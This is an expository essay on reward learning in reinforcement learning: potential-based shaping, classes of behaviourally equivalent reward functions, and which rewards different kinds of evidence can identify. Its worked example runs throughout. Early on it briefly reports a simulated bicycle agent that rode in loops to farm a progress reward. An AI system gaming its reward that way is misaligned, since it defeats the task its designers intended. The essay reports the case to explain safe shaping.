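# Is there a true reward beyond the class of behaviourally equivalent rewards?

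## Rewards, shaping and the question of a true reward

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to act by collecting numerical rewards. A *reward function* supplies these rewards by assigning a number to each step of the agent's activity. Usually a designer writes the function to specify the task. Since the late 1990s, researchers have also started from behaviour, such as an expert's demonstrations, and inferred a reward function that would explain it.

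In both kinds of work, very different reward functions can make an agent behave in exactly the same way, and a simple mathematical method produces as many of them as anyone likes. Nobody disputes the method, but people can still dispute whether, once two reward functions agree on all behaviour, there is any further question about which of them gives the real reward.

### Decision processes and returns

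The standard model of a task in reinforcement learning is the *Markov decision process*. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) build it from six parts: a set of states, a set of actions, the *transition dynamics* (the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next), a probability distribution over starting states, a reward function R(s, a, s′), and a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1. R(s, a, s′) is the number the agent receives when it takes action a in state s and arrives in state s′. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action.

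The discount factor fixes how much later rewards count. The *return* of a course of events is

R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γR(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ²R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

so a reward one step later shrinks by a factor of γ, a reward two steps later by γ², and so on. A *policy* is a rule that says which action the agent takes, or with what probability, in each state. Since chance may enter through the dynamics, the starting state or the policy itself, what one compares between policies is the expected return, the average over all the ways things could go. An *optimal policy* is one whose expected return no other policy exceeds. Ranking every policy by expected return gives the *policy order*, which holds more information than the optimal policy alone, because it also places the second-best and the terrible.

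For example, an agent starts in state S with a discount factor of 0.9. It can go left to L, go right to D, or stop at once for a reward of 4. The moves to L and D give no reward. The only step from L leads to a goal with a reward of 10, and the only step from D leads to an exit with a reward of 6. The episode ends after either step. Going left therefore returns 0.9 × 10 = 9, going right returns 0.9 × 6 = 5.4, and stopping returns 4, so the optimal policy goes left. A policy that goes left or stops with equal probability has an expected return of 6.5, which is worse than always going left but better than always going right.

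### Potential shaping and why it changes nothing

An agent that receives no reward until it reaches a distant goal learns slowly, so engineers often add rewards along the way, a practice called *reward shaping*. The 2025 version of the course notes *Reward Shaping* traces the idea to B. F. Skinner, who in 1938 described how to build up complex behaviour in animals by guiding them through simpler acts. The added rewards can easily lead the agent away from the intended task. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle and rewarded it for progress towards the goal. The agent learned to ride in a loop, collecting the progress reward repeatedly.

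*Potential shaping* is a form of shaping that cannot go wrong in this way. The engineer picks a function Φ, the *potential*, which gives a number to each state. In practice Φ is often a guess at how promising a state is, but the guess does not have to be any good. The engineer then adds to the reward of every step the term

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

To see what this does to returns, take a course of events that starts in s₀ and passes through s₁, s₂ and so on up to sₙ. The added terms, each with its proper discount, sum to

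[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)].

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) in the second, the γ²Φ(s₂) in the second cancels the −γ²Φ(s₂) in the third, and so on, leaving γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). If the activity ends in sₙ, Φ(sₙ) is zero by convention. If it goes on forever, γⁿΦ(sₙ) approaches zero as n grows, provided that γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded. Either way the total is −Φ(s₀), so shaping lowers every return from the start state s₀ by exactly Φ(s₀), whatever the agent does afterwards.

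The agent does not choose where it starts, so this amount is the same for all policies. With several possible starting states, every policy's expected return falls by the average of Φ over them, which Liu, Summa and colleagues (2026) state as a lemma in *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning*. Subtracting the same constant from every policy's expected return preserves the ranking of all policies, not only which one is best. It also preserves the margins between them. As *Reward Shaping* notes, a policy that falls slightly short of the best before shaping falls short by the same amount afterwards.

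In the example, let Φ(S) = 2, Φ(L) = 5 and Φ(D) = 1, with 0 at the ends.

| Step | Original reward | Added term | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| S to L (left) | 0 | 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 2.5 | 2.5 |
| S to D (right) | 0 | 0.9 × 1 − 2 = −1.1 | −1.1 |
| Stop in S | 4 | 0 − 2 = −2 | 2 |
| L to goal | 10 | 0 − 5 = −5 | 5 |
| D to exit | 6 | 0 − 1 = −1 | 5 |

Going left now returns 2.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 7, going right returns −1.1 + 0.9 × 5 = 3.4, and stopping returns 2. Each return is lower than before by Φ(S) = 2. The coin-tossing policy drops from 6.5 to 4.5 and keeps its rank. Yet the rewards themselves look like those of a different task, because the reward for the goal used to be 4 higher than the reward for the exit, and now the two are equal.

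Shaping gives the agent 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 when it enters L and takes away 5 when it leaves one step later, which at a discount of 0.9 is worth 4.5, so the two cancel. The agent also gains nothing from shaping by going in circles, because it loses whatever it gained on the way towards a promising state when it leaves. The same reasoning explains why end states are given a potential of zero. Suppose the engineer gave the end state reached by stopping a potential of 10. Stopping would then return 4 + 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 11, more than the 7 for going left, and the agent would stop, because the episode ends before the added reward is taken away. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) credits this condition to work by Grześ in 2017 and treats it as the only requirement on the potential when episodes have finite length.

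### The theorem of 1999 and its converse

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published the result for reinforcement learning in 1999, in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. It includes both the safety guarantee just derived and a converse, that potential shaping is the only additive term that is safe under all dynamics. *Robusta* (2021), a paper on automated feature selection, restates the converse precisely: if an added term F does not have the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for any Φ, then for some transition dynamics and some reward function, no optimal policy of the altered task is optimal in the original one. Such a term may still be harmless in a particular task.

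A bonus of 3 for choosing left in S shows the difference. In the current example the bonus is harmless, because going left now returns 12 and the agent still goes left. But suppose that in another task left and right both lead from S to D, and the original reward gives 1 for going right and nothing for going left. Going right is then better by 1 under the original reward, but adding the bonus makes going left better by 2. No potential could have produced this bonus, because the amount that potential shaping adds depends only on the states before and after a step, so it would be the same for both moves.

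*Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) helps explain why the converse holds in general. Suppose that, from any state s, an added term F has the same discounted total T(s) along every route. Splitting off the first step gives T(s) = F(s, a, s′) + γT(s′), which rearranges to F(s, a, s′) = T(s) − γT(s′). This is potential shaping with Φ = −T. So a term that is not potential shaping must have a larger discounted total along one route than along another from the same state. Someone free to choose the dynamics and the original reward can then build a task in which this difference changes which route is optimal.

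The 1999 proof that potential shaping is the only safe addition to a reward assumes that any state might follow any other. In a grid world, where an agent moves between neighbouring squares, this would include jumps across the map that are known to be impossible. Jenner and colleagues need only assume that wherever two different next states are possible, two different actions could lead to them. Uncertainty about where the grid's walls are can therefore be enough for the result to hold.

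The theorem covers only terms added to the reward. Multiplying all rewards by a positive constant also preserves the ranking of policies. When the dynamics are fixed, other changes preserve behaviour too, such as redistribution over next states, which changes the rewards of an action's possible outcomes but keeps their expected value the same.

The central idea predates its use in machine learning. In operations research, *Bounds and Transformations for Discounted Finite Markov Decision Chains* (Porteus, 1975) studied transformations that turn a decision process into an equivalent one that may be easier to solve. *Reward Shaping* credits Porteus with the first formal description and with a result similar to the 1999 guarantee, and credits Ng, Harada and Russell with adding the partial converse. Porteus wanted easier computation and the later authors wanted faster learning, but they all started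 with a given problem and wanted a more convenient version of it.

### Is the goal really worth 10?

An engineer who shapes a reward knows which function came first. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, describes the classical arrangement, in which the added signal speeds up learning and the original objective remains the standard of evaluation. This arrangement depends on knowing which function is the original, which can't be determined from the mathematics alone. Applying the potential −Φ to the shaped rewards in the table gives back the original ones, so each function is a shaped version of the other.

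There are more than two candidates. A reward function in the example consists of five numbers, one per step, and a potential has three values to choose freely, at S, L and D. Whatever values are chosen, the return from going left is 3.6 higher than from going right and 5 higher than from stopping. The shaped versions of the original are exactly the reward functions with these two margins. One of them comes from setting the potential of each state to the best return available from it, so that Φ(S) = 9, Φ(L) = 10 and Φ(D) = 6. The reward is then 0 for going left, −3.6 for going right, −5 for stopping, and 0 for both the goal and the exit. The agent makes the same choices as before, even though it gets no reward for reaching the goal.

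The question becomes pressing when the reward is inferred from data. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), on inferring rewards from expert behaviour, considers whether the data can identify the reward at all before it turns to methods. It concludes that, in a standard model where the expert chooses better actions with higher probability, behaviour alone fixes the reward only up to a potential, however rich the data. So an observer who sees the agent go left in S cannot tell from that choice whether the reward at the goal is 10, 5 or 0. This leaves the question of whether there is nevertheless a fact about what that reward is.

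On the *class-only view*, a reward is nothing more than its *behavioural equivalence class*, the set of all reward functions that give the same result on a stated behavioural test, so there is no true reward beyond the class. If the test is the policy order and the permitted changes are potential shapings, the reward in the example amounts to the two margins, 3.6 and 5, and "the goal is worth 10" is one convenient way of writing them down. Jenner and colleagues write of a reward function that "the only thing that matters is its *equivalence class*", but they limit this to "many cases", such as finding an optimal policy, while the class-only view has no such limit. Liu and colleagues use a similar idea in a method that trains an agent against the worst reward function in a set of plausible ones. Because differences within a class can be "behaviorally irrelevant", they first reduce each class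 in the set to a *canonical form*, a single representative computed by a fixed rule. They offer two different rules for their simplest illustration and do not treat either as uncovering the real reward.

On the *privileged-reward view*, one member of the class is the real reward and the others are not. If the goal is really worth 10 and the exit 6, a function that assigns 5 to both is wrong, even though an agent that follows it makes every choice correctly. Someone who holds this view can accept all the mathematics above and add that there are facts about the reward beyond behaviour. Supporters may disagree about what makes one member the real reward, which might be what the designer wrote, what a person values, or something inside the agent. Much of the literature uses language that fits this view. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*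 (2025) posits a "true reward" and then shows that behaviour identifies it only up to a class. Skalse and colleagues also use a symbol for the true reward function, while remarking that identifying it uniquely is often unnecessary. Such a modelling assumption does not commit anyone to the philosophical claim, so this language is weak evidence of what the researchers believe.

The views differ on what it means for a learned reward to be wrong. Suppose a program infers the shaped rewards in the table, and an evaluator compares them with the original reward. The original is then the *reference reward*, the function used to judge a learned reward. The five errors are 2.5, 1.1, 2, 5 and 1, an average of 2.32. Another program gets four of the five rewards exactly right but puts the reward for stopping at 9.5 instead of 4. Its average error is only 1.1, but its agent stops in S, because 9.5 is more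 than 9, and never reaches the goal.

The second program's reward is wrong on both views. The first program's reward contains no error on the class-only view, where the figure of 2.32 measures a difference in notation, but on the privileged-reward view it contains a real error about the goal and the exit. That error does not affect choices in this task, and whether it would affect them after a change in the dynamics or the discount factor is a separate question. Calling a learned reward "wrong but merely shaped" therefore assumes the privileged-reward view, because only on that view can a reward contain an error that no choice in the present task reveals.

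## Which rewards count as equivalent depends on the behaviour observed

Potential shaping doesn't change an agent's best choices, but best choices are only one kind of behaviour. An observer might instead watch an agent that sometimes errs, or ask a person which of two episodes went better. Each kind of evidence groups reward functions differently, even with the same task and discount factor, so there is no single behavioural equivalence class for people who hold the two views to argue about. On the coarsest test below, rewards are equivalent if they make the same actions best. On the finest, which needs strong assumptions, a reward is equivalent to almost no other reward.

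### Observations as functions of the reward

Skalse and colleagues treat each source of evidence as a function f that takes a reward function and returns something observable, such as the set of optimal policies or the probabilities with which an error-prone agent picks each action. Two reward functions belong to the same group if f returns the same thing for both. If the evidence comes from a reward R*, a sensible learner with unlimited data ends up with a reward R′ for which f(R′) = f(R*), but the data don't determine which member of the group R′ will be.

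The same device describes what someone wants a reward for. Let g be the function that turns a reward into the thing wanted, such as an optimal policy. The evidence f is good enough for g if any two rewards that agree on f also agree on g. Every group under f then lies inside a single group under g, which means that the grouping by f *refines* the grouping by g. When f is good enough for g, a learner can be unsure which reward it has found and still be certain to compute the right policy. Similarly, if two rewards lead to the same action probabilities, they can't be distinguished by anything computed from those probabilities.

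Skalse and colleagues describe a group by listing the changes to a reward that keep f(R) the same. One of these is redistribution over next states, which keeps the expected reward of each action in each state the same. The worked example contains no chance, but if the step from D instead led to one of two exits with equal probability, each giving a reward of 6, redistribution could change these rewards to 12 and 0. The expected reward would still be 6, so an agent in S would have as much reason to go right as before. The definition also allows any change to the reward for an impossible step, such as a jump from S straight to the goal, because a step with probability zero does not affect the expected reward.

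### What perfect choices reveal

An observer who knows all the optimal policies knows which actions are best in each state, and nothing more. The changes that keep this information intact are the *optimality-preserving transformations*. To make one, pick any number Ψ(s) for each state, to serve as the new best return from there. Then choose new rewards so that the expected value of

R(s, a, S′) + γΨ(S′)

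equals Ψ(s) for every action that was optimal before and falls short of Ψ(s) for every action that was not. (S′ is the next state, which may depend on chance.) The best actions remain best, but nothing else about the old reward has to survive.

In the example, let Ψ(S) = 1 and Ψ = 0 everywhere else. One reward function that fits gives 1 for going left and 0 for every other step, including the step to the goal. It has almost nothing in common with the original reward, yet going left is the only optimal choice under both.

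This result assumes that the agent takes every optimal action with positive probability. Without that assumption the observer learns even less, because a reward of zero everywhere makes all actions optimal and so fits any behaviour.

The policy order, meaning how a reward ranks all policies, is a finer test than which policies are optimal. Skalse and colleagues left open exactly which rewards share a policy order. Skalse and Abate (2024) settle this in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showing that two reward functions rank all policies in the same way if and only if they differ by some combination of potential shaping, redistribution over next states and multiplication by a positive constant. They also show that in any task with more than one state or more than two actions, some rewards have the same optimal policies but rank the other policies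 differently.

The example has such a pair, since the original reward ranks always going right (5.4) above always stopping (4), while the reward that gives 1 for going left and nothing else ranks them equally. Doubling all the original rewards doubles the margins by which left beats right and stopping, from 3.6 and 5 to 7.2 and 10, but doesn't change the ranking. So the policy order fixes only the ratio of the two margins, which is 0.72. Someone who holds the class-only view and takes the policy order as the test has to say that the five numbers in this task's reward amount to that one ratio.

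### Why mistakes reveal more

An agent that always takes the best action goes left whether left is better by 3.6 or by 0.001, so its choices don't reveal the size of the margin. The choices of an agent that makes mistakes can reveal it, if the agent makes fewer mistakes when the margin is larger.

The standard model of such an agent is the *Boltzmann-rational* policy. It uses the *advantage* of an action, which is the best return available after taking the action minus the best return available from that state. The best action has an advantage of 0, and all others have negative advantages. The agent picks each action with a probability proportional to exp(β × advantage), where β, the *inverse temperature*, measures how reliable the agent is. When β is very large, the agent rarely errs, and when β is near zero, it chooses almost at random.

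In state S the advantages are 0 for left, −3.6 for right and −5 for stopping. With β = 0.5, the agent goes left about 80% of the time, right 13% and stops 7%. An observer who knows β can calculate the margins from these probabilities. Left is 6.05 times as likely as right, the natural logarithm of 6.05 is 1.8, and 1.8 divided by 0.5 is 3.6. The same calculation for stopping gives 5, so the observer learns both margins and not only their ratio.

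Skalse and colleagues prove that the observer cannot narrow down the reward any further. If two rewards give the same advantages in every state, shaping one of them with the potential Φ(s), the difference between their best returns from s, makes their best returns agree. The returns from each action then agree too. An action's expected immediate reward is its return minus the discounted best return expected from the next state, so the two rewards must also agree on expected immediate rewards. Any remaining difference is redistribution over next states. The class therefore consists of everything that shaping and redistribution can produce, without the scaling that the policy order allows.

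They find the same class for the *maximal causal entropy* policy, which maximises the return plus a bonus for varied choices. The two kinds of agent can behave differently under the same reward, but observing either one leaves the same uncertainty about that reward.

Noise alone does not help. An observer would learn no more about the rewards from an agent that acts at random one time in ten than from a perfect agent, because the random agent's error rate does not depend on how much better one action is than another.

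### Asking people to compare

Much reward learning relies on people who look at two courses of events, or *trajectories*, and say which is better. The usual model again assumes Boltzmann noise. If the trajectories have returns G₁ and G₂, the person prefers the second with probability

exp(βG₂) / (exp(βG₁) + exp(βG₂)).

With β = 0.5, a person who judges by the original reward prefers the left route to the right 86% of the time. The shaped reward from the first section, which is 5 at both the goal and the exit, gives the same percentage because it lowers both routes' returns by 2.

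The noisy comparisons of whole trajectories cannot detect shaping whose potential is the same at all starting states, or changes to the rewards of steps that the agent can never reach. The condition on starting states has no effect in the example, because every episode begins in S. But suppose that some episodes began in L. Under the original reward, an episode from L returns 10 and the left route from S returns 9, so people prefer the episode from L 62% of the time. Under the shaped reward, the returns are 5 and 7, so they prefer it 27% of the time. An agent's choices would not show this difference, because an agent does not choose where it starts. If people compare only trajectories with the same starting point, such as two answers from a language model to one prompt, their comparisons would not show it either, and the returns from each starting point can be determined only up to a separate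 constant.

Comparisons also distinguish rewards that differ only by redistribution. The agent's decision whether to head for the two exits worth 12 and 0 depends only on their average, but a person who sees the agent arrive at one of them judges that exit.

The finest test lets people compare fragments of any length. A fragment can be a single step, and it can even be empty, so that the agent is in some state and nothing happens. An empty fragment has no rewards to add up, so its return is 0. Comparing a single step with it gives the step's reward directly:

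R(s, a, s′) = (1/β) × ln(p / (1 − p)),

where p is the probability that the person prefers the step to the empty fragment. For the step from L to the goal, p is 99.3% under the original reward and 92.4% under the shaped one, and the formula returns 10 and 5. Skalse and colleagues conclude that these comparisons determine the reward of every possible step.

The table sets out the five tests. In a task where the agent can reach every state, each row refines the one above it.

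| Evidence (unlimited data, β known where there is noise) | Changes to the reward that make no difference | What it fixes in the example | Original and shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal policies | Any optimality-preserving transformation | Left is best | Same class |
| Policy order | Shaping, redistribution over next states, positive scaling | Ratio of the margins, 0.72 | Same class |
| Noisily rational policy | Shaping, redistribution over next states | Both margins, 3.6 and 5 | Same class |
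| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Shaping with equal potential at all starting states, any change to unreachable steps | Both margins, 3.6 and 5 | Same class |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments | Any change to impossible steps | All five rewards | Different classes |

Error-free comparisons of whole trajectories would also reveal less here. In the example, an observer would learn only that left beats right and right beats stopping. Raising the reward at the exit from 6 to 9 preserves this order, because going right then returns 8.1. But tossing a coin between left and stopping returns 6.5 on average, which is better than going right before the change and worse after it. For this reason, Skalse and colleagues warn that error-free comparisons can be insufficient in tasks that involve chance, even for finding the best policy.

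Perfect judges can make up for this by comparing lotteries. A person who judges by the original reward is indifferent between going right for certain and a gamble with a 28% chance of going left and a 72% chance of stopping, since 0.28 × 9 + 0.72 × 4 = 5.4. This indifference fixes the ratio of the margins. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of utility, choices between lotteries likewise determine utilities except for their zero and unit.

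Not all kinds of evidence can be ranked by how much ambiguity they leave. Exact scores for whole trajectories would separate the two rewards in the example, because the left route returns 9 under one and 7 under the other. They would detect redistribution, but not a shaping with zero potential at S. The optimal *Q-function*, which gives the best return after each action in each state, detects all shaping but no redistribution. Skalse and colleagues prove that when neither of two sources refines the other, combining them always leaves less ambiguity than either has alone.

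### Does the last row reveal a true reward?

The last row seems to support the privileged-reward view, because it is evidence that the goal is worth 10 rather than 5. When asked to choose between the step to the goal and the step to the exit, people who judge by the original reward pick the goal 88% of the time, while the shaped reward wrongly predicts 50%. This at least refutes the claim that no behaviour could distinguish a reward from its shaped versions.

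The number 10, however, depends on β. The answers give only the product of β and the reward, which for the goal is 5. If β is 0.5, the goal is worth 10, and if β is 1, it is worth 5. More comparisons don't help, because doubling every reward and halving β leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, rely on the same exchange when they shrink the quantities that make up their rewards to a standard size and raise the inverse temperature to match, without loss of generality. To find the scale of a reward, we would need to know how noisy the person's answers are, and the only evidence of that in the model is the same set of answers.

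The zero also depends on an assumption. Suppose people find a clip in which nothing happens restful, and treat it as if it were worth 6. The formula then gives every reward lowered by 6: −6 for going left or right, −2 for stopping, 4 for the goal and 0 for the exit. Going left now has a return of −2.4 and stopping has a return of −2, so an agent trained on these rewards stops. The error changes the agent's behaviour because the left route has two steps and stopping has one, so lowering every reward by the same amount penalises the left route more.

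An analyst with enough data could discover this mistake, because comparisons between non-empty fragments of different lengths would contradict the recovered rewards. But using those comparisons also assumes that people add up rewards and count a missing step as zero. If all the fragments had the same length, adding a constant to every reward would not change any answer. Skalse and colleagues leave open exactly what people's answers determine when fragment length is limited.

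The shape of the noise is easier to test than its size. Suppose the answers follow the Boltzmann formula, but an analyst assumes normally distributed errors. People prefer the goal step to an empty fragment 99.3% of the time, and the exit step to an empty fragment 95.3% of the time. From these figures, the analyst would predict that they prefer the goal to the exit 79% of the time. The true figure is 88%, so the analyst would notice that something was wrong. Skalse and colleagues caution that their results for comparisons "rely very heavily on the precise structure of the decision noise", and that many other kinds of noise would not reveal the size of the differences between returns.

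All this concerns the reward's scale and zero, and a defender of the privileged-reward view could give up both. Observing the choice between goal and exit does not require an empty fragment, and the shaped reward predicts an even split between them at any β. So the original and shaped rewards would still imply different choice probabilities.

I think the more serious difficulty is how people score a fragment. In the model, they add up the rewards inside it and ignore where it leads. But someone who sees the agent move from S to L may well count the move as good because the goal is now one step away. Suppose that people do this systematically, adding the discounted best return from the fragment's last state and subtracting the best return from its first. Their scores are then exactly the returns of a shaped reward, with the best return from each state as its potential. An analyst who assumes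 plain addition would recover that function, which the first section gave for the example, and report that the goal is worth nothing. The analyst cannot tell from the answers whether people add up this odd reward or hold the original one and look ahead. Selecting a single member of the class therefore depends on an assumption about how people judge, and evidence for that assumption would have to come from outside the comparisons.

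A general result by Skalse and Abate explains why such assumptions matter so much. Suppose an analyst's model of the data sorts rewards into exactly the groups the analyst wants to tell apart. If the data arise in any other way, then for some rewards the analyst will either infer the wrong group or face data that no reward would explain under the model. Anyone who wants to recover the exact reward from comparisons of fragments is in this position. Someone who wants only the policy order can tolerate some error, such as a wrong β, which multiplies all the recovered rewards by the same positive number and leaves the ranking unchanged.

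The last row doesn't force anyone to give up the class-only view either, because people's answers are behaviour too. If the test is comparing fragments, the class contains one function (up to impossible steps), and "the goal is worth 10" summarises how people would answer, given a convention about β. But supporters of the view can't speak of *the* class without naming a test. They have to say whether the relevant behaviour is the agent's own choices in the task, in which case the example's original and shaped rewards are equivalent, or people's comparisons of fragments, in which case they differ.

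### Other rewards, continuous spaces and games

The groups also depend on which reward functions the analyst admits. Many models let the reward depend on the state and the action but not on the next state. Skalse and colleagues point out that redistribution then adds no ambiguity, because an action's possible outcomes have no separate rewards to redistribute. If rewards are random draws, the ambiguity grows instead, because an agent that maximises expected return reacts only to their averages.

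The theorems behind the table assume finitely many states and actions. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends identification results to general state and action spaces, including continuous ones such as the positions and forces of a robot arm. The experts in the paper maximise the return plus a bonus for varied choices, like the maximal causal entropy policy above.

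Part of their analysis finds a reward that explains such an expert by multiplying the logarithm of each action's probability by the weight of the bonus, 1/β. In the example, where L and D each offer only one action, this expert also chooses left, right and stopping 80%, 13% and 7% of the time. With β = 0.5, the method gives rewards of −0.44, −4.04 and −5.44 for the three actions in S, and 0 for the steps from L and D. The margins are again 3.6 and 5. So the class in the noisily rational row always contains a reward that is just the observed policy in different notation. This fits the class-only view, but it isn't evidence that the other rewards in the class describe what the expert wants equally well.

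Games add another way for different rewards to produce the same behaviour. Bergerault and colleagues study games in which a leader commits to a policy and a follower responds with Boltzmann noise. The follower's choice depends on the average reward of each of its actions over the leader's possible actions, and an observer can recover these averages only up to a constant. If the leader plays two actions equally often, a follower's action worth 4 against one and 0 against the other looks the same as an action worth 2 against both. This is the same kind of redistribution as before, except that the average is over the leader's actions instead of chance outcomes.

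A leader who wants to use the learned reward to pick a better policy may need the information that has averaged out. Bergerault and colleagues construct games in which no method can guarantee a nearly optimal policy with probability above one half, however long the leader watches responses to one fixed policy. They propose that the leader deliberately vary its policy and observe how the follower reacts. The shortfall from the optimal policy then shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√K, where K is the number of interactions, and they prove that no method can improve on that rate in the worst case.

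## When equivalent rewards come apart in a new setting

The leader in such a game learns more by changing what the follower has to respond to. Changing the setting can also distinguish between rewards that a single agent's choices can't. In the worked example, the original reward gives 4 for stopping, 10 at the goal, 6 at the exit and nothing for the moves to L and D. The shaped reward gives 2.5 for moving to L, −1.1 for moving to D, 2 for stopping, and 5 at both the goal and the exit. An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 goes left under either reward. Suppose the reward values stay the same and one feature of the setting changes at a time.

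### A different discount factor

At a discount factor of 0.3, going left returns 0.3 × 10 = 3 under the original reward, going right returns 1.8 and stopping returns 4, so the agent stops. Under the shaped reward, going left returns 2.5 + 0.3 × 5 = 4, going right returns 0.4 and stopping returns 2, so the agent goes left.

The shaping terms no longer cancel, because the agent still gains 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 on entering L, but the 5 it loses on leaving is now worth only 1.5. With a discount factor of δ, shaping adds (0.9 − δ)Φ(L) − Φ(S) to the left route and (0.9 − δ)Φ(D) − Φ(S) to the right one. These amounts are equal for every potential only if δ is 0.9. An engineer who has only the five shaped numbers can't correct this, but one who kept the original reward and the potential could recompute the shaping terms with 0.3. In that harmless version, going left returns 1, again 2 less than before shaping.

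At discount factors above 0.4, the agent goes left under both rewards. But the two rewards can still rank the other policies differently. At 0.65, going right is slightly worse than stopping under the original reward (3.9 versus 4) and slightly better under the shaped reward (2.15 versus 2).

Limiting how far ahead the agent plans has a similar effect. An agent that considers only the next reward stops under the original reward, because 4 is more than 0, and goes left under the shaped one, because 2.5 is more than 2. It goes right under other members of the class. For example, with a potential of 5 at D and 0 elsewhere, the next reward is 4.5 for going right, 4 for stopping and 0 for going left. So someone who knows the class, and therefore everything about a far-sighted agent's choices, still can't rule out any of the three actions for a one-step planner.

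*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) proves a result that covers both cases. A *discount function* d(t) gives the weight of a reward t steps away. Ordinary discounting sets d(t) = γᵗ, and limited planning sets d(t) = 1 up to some number of steps and 0 after that. The result applies to tasks that always end within a fixed number of steps and in which the agent's actions can affect where it goes next. If two discount functions give different weight to the next step relative to the present one, then for every reward there is another that produces the same noisily rational behaviour under the first function and different behaviour under the second.

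This matters when the observed agent is a person, because behavioural research suggests that people discount hyperbolically, with weights such as 1/(1 + t). In Skalse and Abate's example, buying a gym membership gives a reward of −1, exercising one step later gives −16, and the benefits one step after that give 30. Before buying, the person values the whole plan at −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it looks worthwhile. After buying, the person values exercising at −16 + 30/2 = −1 and would rather go home. A program that infers a reward from such a person's behaviour and then optimises it with ordinary discounting can end up with the wrong policy, even with unlimited data and a correct model of the person. However, the theorem shows only that a misleading reward fits the data, not that a particular learning method would choose it.

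### Different dynamics

Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 again, but the destinations are swapped, so that left leads to D and right leads to L. Under the original reward, going right returns 9 and going left returns 5.4, so the agent goes right. Under the shaped reward, the agent's choice depends on how the numbers are stored.

| Storage of the shaped reward | Left (now to D) | Right (now to L) | Choice |
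|---|---|---|---|
| By state and next state | −1.1 + 4.5 = 3.4 | 2.5 + 4.5 = 7 | Right |
| By state and action | 2.5 + 4.5 = 7 | −1.1 + 4.5 = 3.4 | Left |

With the first kind of storage, the 2.5 is attached to arriving in L, whichever action leads there, so the agent still makes the right choice. The 1999 guarantee ensures this for any dynamics, as long as the discount factor stays the same. With the second kind, the 2.5 is attached to the action left, wherever it leads, so the agent goes to D and loses 3.6 by the original reward.

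Before the swap, left beats right by 3.6 under both the original and the shaped reward, so the agent's choice doesn't distinguish them. When a reward depends on state and action, this margin can come from the moves themselves, from what follows them, or partly from each. Under the original reward it comes entirely from what follows, since the goal is worth 4 more than the exit and 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, while under the shaped reward it comes entirely from the moves. If x is the part that comes from the moves, right beats left by 3.6 − 2x after the swap, so the agent chooses correctly only if x is below 1.8.

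A reward could also have a separate entry for every combination of state, action and next state. The new task then uses the entry for going left from S and arriving in D. That step was impossible in the old task, so no behaviour there could have constrained the entry.

Redistributing reward over next states causes the same problem when all the steps are possible. Suppose a gamble has two equally likely outcomes. One reward function gives 10 for the first outcome and 0 for the second, and another gives 0 and 10. The expected reward is 5 under both, so an agent prefers the gamble to a certain reward of 4. If the probability of the first outcome rises to 90%, the expected reward becomes 9 under the first function and 1 under the second, so only an agent with the second function prefers the certain 4.

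Skalse and colleagues prove that such differences can be arbitrarily large. Their Theorem 4.2 applies to any original reward, any old and new dynamics, and any choice of target number for each action in each state. It shows that the original reward can be redistributed so that expected rewards stay the same under the old dynamics but equal the targets under the new dynamics, for every action whose outcome probabilities have changed.

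In the gamble, let the outcomes pay x and y. To leave behaviour at even odds unchanged, they must satisfy 0.5x + 0.5y = 5. To make the gamble worth 100 at the new odds, they must satisfy 0.9x + 0.1y = 100. The solution is x = 123.75 and y = −113.75. A solution exists for any target value because the two probability distributions differ, so the left side of one equation is never a multiple of the other.

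So if the dynamics differ for enough actions, evidence from the old task essentially doesn't constrain what the learned reward favours in the new one. Skalse and colleagues extend this result to all data that can be computed from a Q-function, including the behaviour of optimal and noisily rational agents. They apply it to a robot that learns in a simulator and then works in a slightly different real world.

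The theorem allows rewards of any size, though, and a small change in the dynamics does much harm only if the rewards are extreme. If the odds move from 50:50 to 51:49, the gamble's value falls to 1 only with rewards of −195 and 205. If all rewards lie between 0 and 10, the value stays between 4.9 and 5.1. The result also requires rewards that depend on the next state. It doesn't apply to rewards that depend only on the state and action, but those still have the problem with the swap.

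### Rewards that depend only on the state

One proposed remedy is to learn a reward that cannot depend on actions. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) presents an algorithm based on this idea. The algorithm trains a classifier to distinguish the expert's steps from the agent's, and trains the agent to produce steps that the classifier misclassifies as the expert's. It then extracts the reward from the classifier.

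If the classifier can use states and actions freely, the extracted reward ends up as the expert's advantage function. Leaving aside the bonus for varied choices in their model, in the worked example this would be the shaped reward from the first section that pays nothing at the goal or the exit. An agent trained on it after the swap still goes left, because the reward attaches no value to where the moves lead. Fu and colleagues call such a reward *entangled* with the dynamics. To avoid it, they split the classifier's score into

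g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s),

where g depends only on the state and h is a learned potential. The hope is that h absorbs all the shaping and leaves a clean reward in g.

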